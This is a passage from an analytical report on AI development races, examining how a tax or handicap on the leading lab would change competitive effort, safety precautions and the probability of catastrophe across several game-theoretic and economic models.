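With three labs, a month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 2.5% of its stake. Discounting adds another 0.25% to the loss from waiting a month. Because the lab counts only a third of the hazard, it will wait another month only if that lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by about 8.3%. Under a rule that set the same pace for all the labs, waiting would not change their odds and all of the hazard would count, so they would accept a month's delay that lowered the hazard by 0.25%.

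Each additional lab raises this hurdle:

| Labs | Hurdle for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 75% probability of catastrophe with three labs is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ so that three labs would spend 50% of their compute on research. The model can't show that the risk with three labs would be 75%, only how it changes from that starting point. The results are also very sensitive to κ. If being first mattered half as much, three labs would spend only 8% on research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%, slightly lower than with two labs in the baseline. A policy that made second place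 more valuable could therefore reduce the risk as much as removing a competitor.

### How much danger a new lab adds

The table also assumes that a fixed amount of hazard is divided equally among the labs, so each lab carries a third of it when there are three labs and a quarter when there are four. A fourth lab therefore adds danger only by making all the labs race harder.

Gan also considers a fixed hazard for each lab. The discounting part of the hurdle then stays at 0.75% for any number of labs. The contest part peaks at three labs, because beyond that each lab's expected share of the prize is small compared with the rest of its business. Gan's formula gives a hurdle of about 8.3% with three labs, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so research shares can fall as labs are added.

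Total risk still rises in all of Gan's calibrated cases as the number of labs grows from one to five. If a fourth lab joined and all four kept spending 50% on research, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 84%. With the lower hurdle they would spend a little less, so the increase would be slightly smaller.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, make a third assumption, that the danger depends only on the most advanced developer, so even a rival just behind adds no danger of its own. In that case, a weak newcomer drawn in by the tax would affect the danger only if it made the leader go further.

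Of the three, a fixed hazard per lab seems the most natural for accidents and loss of control, since each lab trains its own models and any of them could go wrong. But less capable models are probably less dangerous, so a newcomer well behind the leader would add less than the full fixed hazard.

### From identical labs to a tax on one leader

Bueno de Mesquita et al. and Gan both compare races with different numbers of equal firms. A tax on the leader instead weakens one developer and may let a small one enter. In the lottery example, the third developer has only a 6.7% chance of winning, so going from two developers to three is a much smaller change than in Gan's table.

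One way to measure the change is the effective number of competitors, which is one divided by the sum of their squared chances of winning. It is 1.8 before the tax, 2 after the tax without entry, and about 2.3 with entry. Nearly half of the increase comes from making the first two developers equal, an effect that models of identical labs can't represent.

In Gan's closest case to a tax on one leader, one of the three labs limits research to 10% of its compute. The other two cut their share slightly, from 50% to 46%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. The same limit on all three labs would lower it to 52%. This suggests that slowing one developer helps less than slowing everyone. But the limited lab in this example starts level with its rivals and falls behind, while a tax on a real leader would let its rivals catch up.

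The rivals' response is uncertain too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution, according to UChicago Harris. In Gan's model, slight restraint by one lab slows its rivals if the prize is large compared with the labs' other business, and speeds them up otherwise. With three labs, the threshold is a prize worth three times each lab's other business, the same ratio Gan uses as a baseline.

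In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh do allow for a leader and a follower. In one pattern they describe, the follower always races, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. If developers behaved this way, a tax that slowed the leader before it paused would leave the follower less far behind when the pause began, so the pause could end sooner.

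## What happens when developers expect the tax in a long race

AI developers compete repeatedly, and a company that is behind in one generation of models may lead in the next. If a tax falls on whoever is ahead, every developer that hopes to lead also expects to pay it. The tax helps laggards catch up, so rivals are level more often, which is when they tend to work hardest. But it also makes leading less valuable, so level rivals have less reason to try to pull ahead.

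### Races with many stages

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which luck matters and two competitors can adjust their effort as the gap between them changes. They found that both try harder as the gap shrinks, and that the leader tries harder than the follower.

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, had already solved a similar model, a tug-of-war in which the first firm to get a certain number of steps ahead wins the prize. A firm that exerts effort *x* completes its next step at rate *x*, at a cost of *x*²/2 per unit of time. In equilibrium, its effort equals the amount by which one more step would raise its expected payoff. A firm that is *n* steps ahead exerts 2^(−*n*(*n*−1)/2) times as much effort as in a tie, where *n* is negative if the firm is behind.

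The table sets each firm's effort in a tie at 100. The chances of winning are original calculations that assume a firm needs a long lead to win the prize.

| Lead (steps) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 80% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 96% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 14.1 | 99.5% |

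The follower eases off first because catching up would only put it in a tie, where the two firms together can expect to keep only 39% of the prize after paying for their effort. The leader gains more from its next step, which improves its odds of winning and discourages its rival, so it can soon ease off too.

If a surprise tax turned a two-step lead into a tie, total effort would more than triple. This is a much stronger reason to worry about levelling than in one-time contests, where the discouragement effect was weak unless luck had little influence on the outcome.

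Vickers also solved a race with a fixed finishing line, in which the first firm to complete three steps wins. When the firms are level, each exerts effort equal to 0.30 times the prize at the start, 0.36 with two steps left and 0.67 with one step left. So if AI developers believe they are close to a decisive breakthrough, bringing them level could intensify the race more than it would have earlier.

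*Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version of the model that allows for unequal competitors, finds a similar discouragement effect in some cases. Laboratory evidence is mixed. In the experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), players tried hardest when tied and least when behind. But an earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty*, found only limited support for the theory, and leaders didn't invest more than followers who were close behind.

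### Innovating to escape a tie

Unlike the tug-of-war, which ends when somebody wins, the race in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) never ends. Each industry has two firms, and a firm that falls behind has to catch up before it can take the lead. When the firms are level, they compete away much of their profit, so they invest heavily to get ahead.

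In this model, a laggard catches up through its own research and through imitation, which is easier when patents are weak. A tax that slowed the leader would have some of the same effects as easier imitation. Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth because it creates more ties, except when competition is already close to perfect. A lot of imitation always slows growth, because nobody invests much in a lead that will vanish almost at once.

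Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tested a version of this model with data on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell, in an inverted U that peaked at margins of about 5% of sales.

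Their explanation depends on how often firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms are comfortable and stay level for a long time, so more competition mostly encourages them to break away. When competition is intense, level firms break away quickly, and the laggard has little to gain from catching up because nobody makes money in a tie. One firm is then ahead most of the time, so more competition mostly discourages laggards.

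More competition could cause more innovation, or innovation could change how much competition there is. To separate the two, the study used privatisations, antitrust decisions and the European single market, which changed competition in different industries at different times. The inverted U remained. It also appeared when innovation was measured by research spending instead of patents, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

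Later findings are less clear. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship in data on US manufacturers, rather than an inverted U. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the British data and found that the inverted U held up, but had major concerns about using patents to measure innovation.

The inverted U describes how innovation changes with competition, so it doesn't predict the effect of a tax on leaders. More competition reduces the profits of level firms and so increases the reward for breaking away, while the tax reduces that reward. A more relevant result in the British data is that industries whose firms had similar productivity produced more patents at any given degree of competition. This fits the idea that level rivals innovate more, although such industries may differ in other ways.

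### The two effects of an expected tax

Suppose two developers are either level or one step apart. When they are level, each breaks away at rate *b*, and when one is ahead, the other catches up at rate *c*. Over a long race, breakaways and catch-ups must happen equally often. The race is therefore level for a share *c*/(2*b* + *c*) of the time, and the number of breakaways per period is 2*b* times that share.

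With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the race is level 20% of the time and has 0.40 breakaways per period. The table shows what happens if a tax doubles the catch-up rate. The calculations are original and use invented rates.

| | Breakaway rate, each | Catch-up rate | Time spent level | Breakaways per period | Advances per period if leaders keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 | 1.20 |
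| Tax, same effort in a tie | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Tax, less effort in a tie | 0.6 | 1 | 45% | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The second row describes developers that don't expect to pay the tax when they lead in future, perhaps because they think the government will soon repeal it. They are level more often and still try just as hard to get ahead, so the race speeds up by two-thirds. In the third row they expect the tax, and each breaks away at a rate of only 0.6. The race is level even more often, partly because ties last longer, but breakaways increase much less. So a tax that developers expect to be temporary could speed up the race more than a permanent one.

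The breakaway rate of 0.6 is an assumption. The model by Aghion and colleagues makes it possible to calculate the rate instead, from the condition

*b*²/2 + (*r* + *h*)*b* = *G*

where *r* is the interest rate, *h* is the rate at which laggards catch up without any effort of their own, and *G* is the extra profit from getting ahead, scaled by the cost of research. The condition treats *h* like an addition to the interest rate, because a lead that may soon disappear is like a payment that may never arrive.

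With *r* = 0, *h* = 0 and *G* = 0.5, the breakaway rate is 1, as in the first row. The catch-up rate is 0.5 if getting ahead adds four times as much profit as catching up. To double the catch-up rate, the tax has to raise *h* to about 0.83, because laggards cut their own effort from 0.5 to 0.17 when they get help. The breakaway rate then falls to 0.47, which is lower than the rate assumed in the table. The race is level 52% of the time and has 0.48 breakaways per period.

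That is about as high as breakaways can go in this example. Stronger help for laggards would reduce them, and they would be back to 0.40 once the catch-up rate had nearly quadrupled.

A tax might also take money from the leader without helping anyone catch up. In the same example, if the tax took a fifth of the leader's profits and laggards earned nothing, the race would be level 21% of the time instead of 20%. But breakaways would fall from 0.40 to 0.36, because leading would be worth less. So a tax can slow the race even if it leaves the leader's training plans unchanged, because it discourages rivals that hope to lead.

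### Leaders that keep working

Counting only breakaways assumes that a leader stops innovating until its rival catches up. This is roughly right in the model when each innovation is so large that the leader has little left to gain, but it describes AI companies poorly. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the leader keeps advancing at the same rate as in a tie and a laggard can close any gap in one jump.

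When leaders keep working, levelling the race adds only a second developer at the frontier, while lower effort slows the frontier all the time. The tax therefore slows the race, from 1.20 advances per period to 0.87. Any fall in effort of more than about 12% would make the taxed race slower than the untaxed one. If leaders stopped working, effort would have to fall by two-thirds to have the same effect.

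Levelling also matters less if the developers are often level already. Suppose the catch-up rate starts at 2, so the race is level half the time. If the tax raises that rate to 4 and leaders stop working when they are ahead, a one-third fall in the breakaway rate cancels the increase in the number of breakaways.

Leads in AI are short, and leading developers don't stop, so a permanent tax is more likely to slow the race than the tug-of-war suggests. But this depends on developers caring about their profits several model generations from now. A developer that expects the next generation to decide everything has little reason to worry about a tax on later leads.

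### Why protecting long leads speeds up growth

So far, the handicap has been the same for every lead. In *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012) asked whether it should depend on the size of the lead. In their model, the government decides how quickly followers may copy a leader's technology, and it can set different rates for leaders one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. They compare this to "state-dependent handicapping" in a tournament.

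One might expect the best policy to restrict the firms that are furthest ahead, since those do the least research. Acemoglu and Akcigit found the opposite. In their main simulation, where each step improves productivity by 5%, the best policy allows copying at these rates:

| Leader's position | Yearly rate at which protection ends | Average length of protection |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0.71 | About 17 months |
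| Two steps ahead | 0.08 | About 12 years |
| Three or more steps ahead | 0 | Permanent |

This policy raises growth from 1.86% a year under permanent protection for everyone to 2.04%, with fewer people working in research. It maximises welfare, but Acemoglu and Akcigit report that the growth-maximising policy is very similar. Their earlier working paper, *State-Dependent Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2006), states the result for growth directly.

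Firms respond to what the next step is worth. Suppose a one-step lead is worth 100 and a two-step lead is worth 150, so the second step is worth 50. If the government allows copying that cuts the value of the one-step lead to 50 but doesn't affect the two-step lead, the second step becomes worth 100, and the leader hurries to take it.

Protecting long leads also encourages firms that don't have one yet. A one-step lead is more valuable if it can grow into a secure two-step lead, so even firms that are level have more reason to try to pull ahead. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this the trickle-down effect.

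In another version, where followers catch up one step at a time, firms are level in only 2% of industries if protection lasts 50 years on average. The best uniform policy shortens protection to about nine years, which raises that share to 16%. But growth falls from 2.5% to 2.3%, because the loss of incentives outweighs the benefit of more ties. The policy still improves welfare, since closer competition lowers prices. Giving more protection to firms with longer leads brings growth back to 2.5%.

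A possible real example is the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, which began in 1998. Acemoglu and Akcigit report that Microsoft's research spending then appeared to decline relative to the industry average, as did that of the other top software and IT companies, even though restrictions on Microsoft partly helped them. Those companies may have concluded that becoming dominant was no longer worth as much, but Acemoglu and Akcigit acknowledge that the declines could have entirely different causes.

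### Reading the result in reverse

Acemoglu and Akcigit treat faster innovation as a benefit. A regulator who thinks AI is advancing too fast might want the opposite policy, which would handicap developers with long leads but not those with short ones. A progressive tax does something like this if longer leads come from larger training runs.

A simpler version of their model shows how the two kinds of handicap differ. Leads can't exceed two steps, and each unit of effort costs the same. If the government allows copying at rate η, the firms' efforts change by these amounts, as long as none of them falls to zero:

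| Firm's position | Copying of one-step leads only | Copying of two-step leads only | Copying of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | +η | −2η | −η |
| Level | 0 | −2η | −2η |
| One step behind | −η | −2η | −3η |
| Two steps behind | 0 | −4η | −4η |

Letting firms copy two-step leads reduces everyone's effort, except that of a leader already two steps ahead, which does no research in this version. Letting them copy only one-step leads makes the leader work harder and doesn't change the effort of level firms. The result for level firms depends on the cost of effort being constant. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, where each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, copying of one-step leads discourages level firms too.

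This gives a regulator worried about speed a reason to prefer a tax bracket to a notch. A notch, which is a lump charge for crossing a threshold, discourages a developer from getting slightly ahead, but once the developer has decided to pay, it might as well train a much larger model. A bracket keeps discouraging it from going further. A schedule with several rising rates would be even closer to a handicap that grows with the lead.

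Some caution is necessary because Acemoglu and Akcigit looked for the best policy for growth and welfare, not the one that slows innovation most. They also say they were not trying to give practical policy advice. Even in their model, the best policy raises growth by only about a tenth compared with permanent protection, so reversing it might not slow AI much.

Patents also differ from a tax in that the follower gets the leader's technology when protection ends, and so catches up immediately. A compute tax doesn't transfer any technology, and a leader with better algorithms can keep them secret. So the tax would probably create fewer ties than weaker patents would. But it would still discourage developers from seeking a long lead, as long as they expected that lead to require very large training runs.

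## Why a smaller lead can lower safety

Contest models explain how hard developers compete, but most leave out safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, focuses on it. In its model, a developer can be careful without losing the race only to the extent that it is ahead, so a tax that shortens the lead usually makes the race more dangerous. Several later models build on this one, and the danger appears smaller in some of them.

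### A race decided by capability minus safety

Each developer has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winner's *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

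A developer's payoff is:

- 1 if it wins and there is no disaster
- 1 − *e* if a rival wins and there is no disaster
- 0 if there is a disaster

The variable *e* measures a developer's enmity toward its rivals. At *e* = 0, the developer doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If a disaster is worth 0 to the developer and its own safe victory is worth 1, then at *e* = 0.8 a rival's safe victory is worth 0.2.

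The model measures capability and safety in the same units. With a lead of 0.4, the leader could go 40% of the way to total safety and still tie with a rival that took no precautions. If total safety took 20 months, this lead would be eight months.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning narrowly is then worth almost *s* − Δ, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard is indifferent when

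*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* = Δ/*e*

If the leader were more careful than this, the laggard would undercut it and win. If the leader were less careful, it would be taking an unnecessary risk. The leader's safety is therefore Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

With Δ = 0.4 and *e* = 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.5. To win, the laggard would have to go below 0.1, for a payoff of at most 0.1, and it can get 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 by letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.14 from losing.

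The laggard loses, but its choice still limits how careful the leader can be. It chooses a safety level of 0.1, which makes the scores equal, and the leader wins the tie. If the laggard chose a higher safety level, the leader could also be more careful and still win.

### Adding a handicap

The paper doesn't include taxes or handicaps. This report adds a simple handicap that subtracts *h* from the leader's capability, as a tax might do by shrinking the leader's training run. The lead becomes Δ − *h*, and the winner's safety becomes |Δ − *h*|/*e*, capped at 1. The table uses the same lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8.

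| Handicap | Who is ahead | Winner's safety | Original leader's expected payoff | Original laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader, by 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Leader, by 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Laggard, by 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Laggard, by 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | Laggard, by 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Until the developers are tied, each 0.1 of handicap lowers safety by 0.125. At a tie, each developer can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until neither takes any and disaster is certain. A larger handicap puts the laggard ahead, and safety recovers as its lead grows. The race becomes safer than it was without the tax only if the handicap is more than twice the original lead.

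A progressive tax is unlikely to put the trailing developer ahead. If the developers are equally efficient and face the same schedule, the tax can shrink or eliminate the lead but won't reverse it, because the developer with the larger budget can still afford a training run at least as large as its rival's. The worst design in this model is a very steep rate above a threshold that both can reach, because both might stop there and tie.

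The laggard also loses from a small handicap. In the table, a handicap of 0.2 halves its expected payoff, because it still doesn't win and the leader's AI is more dangerous. It gains only if the handicap exceeds 0.48. Laggards that understood the model would therefore oppose a mild progressive tax, although real laggards might care more about market share than about a disaster.

If the lead is very long, however, a small handicap doesn't lower safety. A leader that is ahead by 1.2 when enmity is 0.8 already chooses total safety with 0.4 to spare, so the first 0.4 of handicap makes no difference.

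For shorter leads, safety is proportional to the lead. In the earlier example where the leader had the larger training run, the tax cut its lead from 8.2 months to 6.8, so safety would fall by 17%. In the example where the leader had the smaller run, the tax lengthened its lead from 2.1 months to 3.5, so safety would rise by almost two-thirds. These percentages don't depend on how long total safety takes, provided it takes more time than the leader has, with or without the tax.

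### How far enmity would have to fall

A handicap leaves safety unchanged if enmity falls in the same proportion as the lead. For safety not to fall, the new enmity must be at most *e* × (1 − *h*/Δ). In the example, a handicap of 0.2 halves the lead, so enmity would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.4. If the tax made the developers exactly level, any enmity would reduce safety to zero.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add an agreement that the winner will give away part of its profits, which lowers enmity, and they get a formula consistent with this rule. Armstrong and colleagues suggest other ways to lower enmity, such as building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. A tax on training runs does none of these things by itself, and it could raise enmity if the leader believed that its rivals had lobbied for it.

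### What developers know about each other

So far both developers have known exactly how far apart they are. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for developers that know less. They assume that each developer's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a developer can gain a lot by skipping precautions. With *n* developers, the safety levels are as follows, each up to 1:

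- If nobody knows any capabilities, including their own, everyone chooses μ/(*en*).
- If each developer knows only its own capability, it chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows all the capabilities, the winner's safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap between the top two.

The first formula comes from balancing the benefit of a small cut in safety against the extra danger. A cut of size ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But if the developer wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, the cut also raises the chance of a disaster by ε. The two effects cancel when *es*/μ = 1/*n*.

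The table gives the probability of disaster for an enmity of 0.8, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Developers | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 5 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 7% | 19% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 21% | 39% |

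The race is safest when developers know nothing about anyone's capabilities. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and on the importance of skill, μ. A developer that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so a dangerous winner is likely only if all the developers are weak. The chance of that falls quickly as μ grows. When all capabilities are known, a dangerous winner requires only that the top two developers be close in capability, and the chance of that falls more slowly.

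If the government taxed training compute and published each company's tax bill, rivals could work out the size of the company's training runs. Based on the table, this could make the race safer or more dangerous. Keeping tax returns confidential would prevent rivals from learning this information from them.

### More developers and more skill

When all the capabilities are known, additional developers make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between the top two. That gap averages μ/(*n* + 1), so it is half as large with five developers as with two. A weak newcomer that stays in third place has no effect on the winner's safety, which is a reason to worry less about small developers that enter because of the tax. Adding firms also carries a separate danger, the shift toward speed that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

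Extra developers make the race safer in one case, when skill is very important and each developer knows only its own capability. A larger field then makes it more likely that the winner is strong and has little reason to cut corners. With μ = 8 and an enmity of 0.8, the risk falls from 1.7% with two developers to 0.7% with five.

The importance of skill also affects how much harm a handicap does. Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and the government subtracts 0.2 from the leader's capability. In an original calculation with an enmity of 0.8, the average risk rises from 59% to 74% when μ is 1, but only from 19% to 26% when μ is 4. In the second case, the leader is often so far ahead that it can lose 0.2 and still choose total safety.

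Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change how much skill matters, because that depends mainly on the technology. The best option might be to direct research toward approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time.

### Races with some luck

The collapse to zero safety at a tie depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model but add luck. Two states race for a powerful military technology, and if their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

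exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 5, a score advantage of 0.1 gives odds of about 1.6 to 1, and at *m* = 10 it gives odds of 2.7 to 1. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that rivals who learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while rivals who learn they are close cut safety sharply. In the paper's main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the first effect is stronger when *m* is below about 6, so the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. Above that, in more decisive races, making capabilities public makes the race more dangerous.

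They also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skipping precautions is more likely to pay off. If states don't know their rivals' capabilities, any nonzero risk always rises with *m*. If capabilities are public, their proof shows only that the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one that is almost a coin toss.

When luck plays a part in the race and capabilities are public, the safety levels have no simple formula, but they can be found numerically. The risks of disaster below are this report's own calculations for an enmity of 0.8.

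| Lead | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | Highest score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 39% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 70% | 75% |
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Removing a lead of 0.4 raises the risk in all three cases, but by only 11 percentage points when *m* is 5, compared with 50 points when the highest score always wins. When the developers are tied, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. At *m* = 2.5, both therefore choose total safety even in a tie, so closing the gap between them does not raise the risk.

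The top row shows why decisive races are usually, but not always, more dangerous. At *m* = 10, the leader's safety is 0.50 and the laggard's is 0.23, and the laggard wins 22% of the time. When the highest score always wins, the less safe laggard never wins.

According to the contest sections, a tax that evens the race is most likely to increase total effort when luck matters little. Losing a lead also reduces safety the most in such a race.

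Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's precautions matter, as they would if both developers ran dangerous tests. This makes the race riskier, partly because each developer's precautions do less to prevent a disaster, so it has less reason to take them, and partly because the loser tends to be less careful than the winner.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give offer some support, but less than the mathematics might suggest. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States launched its own within four months. This fits the claim that close rivals hurry, but it is little evidence of how much safety the Americans gave up. In the missile race, the Americans wrongly thought they were far behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this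 to secrecy, because the Soviet Union never proved its boasts. But the same case could be evidence that countries race harder when they think they are far behind.

The atomic bomb is a better illustration of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take and greatly increased funding. It later went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists had worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

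### Whether leaders use their lead for safety

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader uses as much of its lead as it can for precautions, because winning by a larger margin brings no extra reward. A real AI company earns more from a more capable system, so it may prefer to keep improving its system instead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this. Two firms choose how fast to develop, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and both are in danger whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. In the simplest version, the hazard is constant as long as capability is above the safe level. The important quantities are:

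- *g*, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of development
- α, the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits
- β, the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them

Firms at the edge of what is safe can keep to a safe pace only if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, racing at full speed in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between them, firms might keep to a safe pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

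In one example from the paper that falls in this middle range, the leader is exactly at the safe level and slightly ahead of its rival. Slowing down until the rival caught up would be worthwhile if both then kept to a safe pace. But if the rival would keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so it races.

A lead therefore improves safety only if the leader thinks the danger is serious enough and, in the middle range, expects its rival to slow down too. When developers think the danger is low, the leader would race anyway, so a tax that shortened its lead would reduce safety only a little.

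### What a month is worth to the leader and the laggard

Another measure of the pressure on each developer is how much it would gain by arriving a month earlier. Gan mainly studies equal labs, but the same contest formula works for unequal ones. This report's own calculation uses two labs, each with a base stake of 1 that it keeps whether or not it wins. The prize is worth 3, and κ, the advantage of finishing earlier, is again 0.075.

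If one lab is 12 months ahead, its odds are exp(0.075 × 12) = 2.46 to 1, so it wins 71% of the time. The value of a month then follows in three steps:

1. Arriving a month earlier raises either lab's chance of winning by about 0.075 × 0.71 × 0.29, or 1.54 percentage points.
2. The prize is worth 3, so this adds about 0.046 to either lab's expected payoff.
3. The leader already expects 1 + 3 × 0.71 = 3.13, so its gain is 1.5%. The laggard expects only 1 + 3 × 0.29 = 1.87, so its gain is 2.5%.

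When two labs are tied, a month adds 1.875 percentage points to either lab's chance of winning. Each lab's expected payoff is 2.5, so the month raises that payoff by 2.25%. This agrees with Gan's hurdle of 5% for two equal labs, which is twice this gain plus 0.5% for discounting.

| Lead | Value of a month to the leader | Value of a month to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.77% | 1.92% |
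| 12 months | 1.48% | 2.48% |
| 6 months | 1.89% | 2.47% |
| 3 months | 2.08% | 2.38% |
| None | 2.25% | 2.25% |

These percentages show how much a month of safety work has to improve a lab's prospects before the lab is willing to do it. They leave out discounting, which adds 0.25% to each. Going from a 12-month lead to a tie raises the leader's requirement by about half and lowers the laggard's by about a tenth, so the leader comes under more pressure and the laggard slightly less. Cutting a 24-month lead to 12 months puts more pressure on both labs, because the laggard now has a realistic chance of winning.

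The pressure also changes gradually, with no sudden collapse at a tie. Gan's value of κ implies a race in which luck matters a lot. Multiplying κ by the number of months that total safety would take gives the decisiveness *m* used by Emery-Xu and colleagues. If total safety would take 24 months, *m* is only 1.8, and two level developers with an enmity of 0.8 would still choose total safety. For *m* to reach 5, total safety would have to take more than five years.

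The labs in Gan's model take large risks anyway, because each further month of delay adds less safety than the one before. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, every step toward total safety is equally valuable, so a developer that finds the first step worthwhile is more likely to take the rest.

A 12-month lead would be exceptional in AI. On Epoch AI's index of language model capabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. The time a model spends in the lead is only a rough guide to how far ahead it is. But if leads are now about three months, eliminating one would raise the value of a month to the leader only from 2.08% to 2.25%. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, losing the same three months would reduce the leader's safety to zero.

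## When a close race is safer than an uneven one

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so shortening the lead either makes the race more dangerous or changes nothing. That result assumes that developers choose their precautions once and that a trailing developer can't win by luck. A close race is sometimes safer in models where a trailing developer can get lucky, or where developers watch each other and change speed.

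### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing over many periods to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, it has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and then decides whether to wait or deploy and, if it deploys, which version of the technology to use.

More powerful versions are more likely to win the race, but a state understands its most powerful version least, so that version is also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 1 has only one version, which it barely understands. At level 2, it can choose the weaker level-1 version, which by then it understands fairly well. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works.

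Each time a state tries to deploy, it wins the race, causes a disaster for both states, or fails harmlessly, in which case the race continues. A state's utility is −1 if there is a disaster, −*e* if it loses the race, and 0 if it wins, where *e* is the enmity, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. If the laggard deploys, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. A state that expects to lose the race anyway might accept these poor odds. The attempt ends the race 14% of the time, and in those cases the laggard's average loss is 11/14, or 0.79. It therefore deploys if its expected loss from waiting is greater than 0.79.

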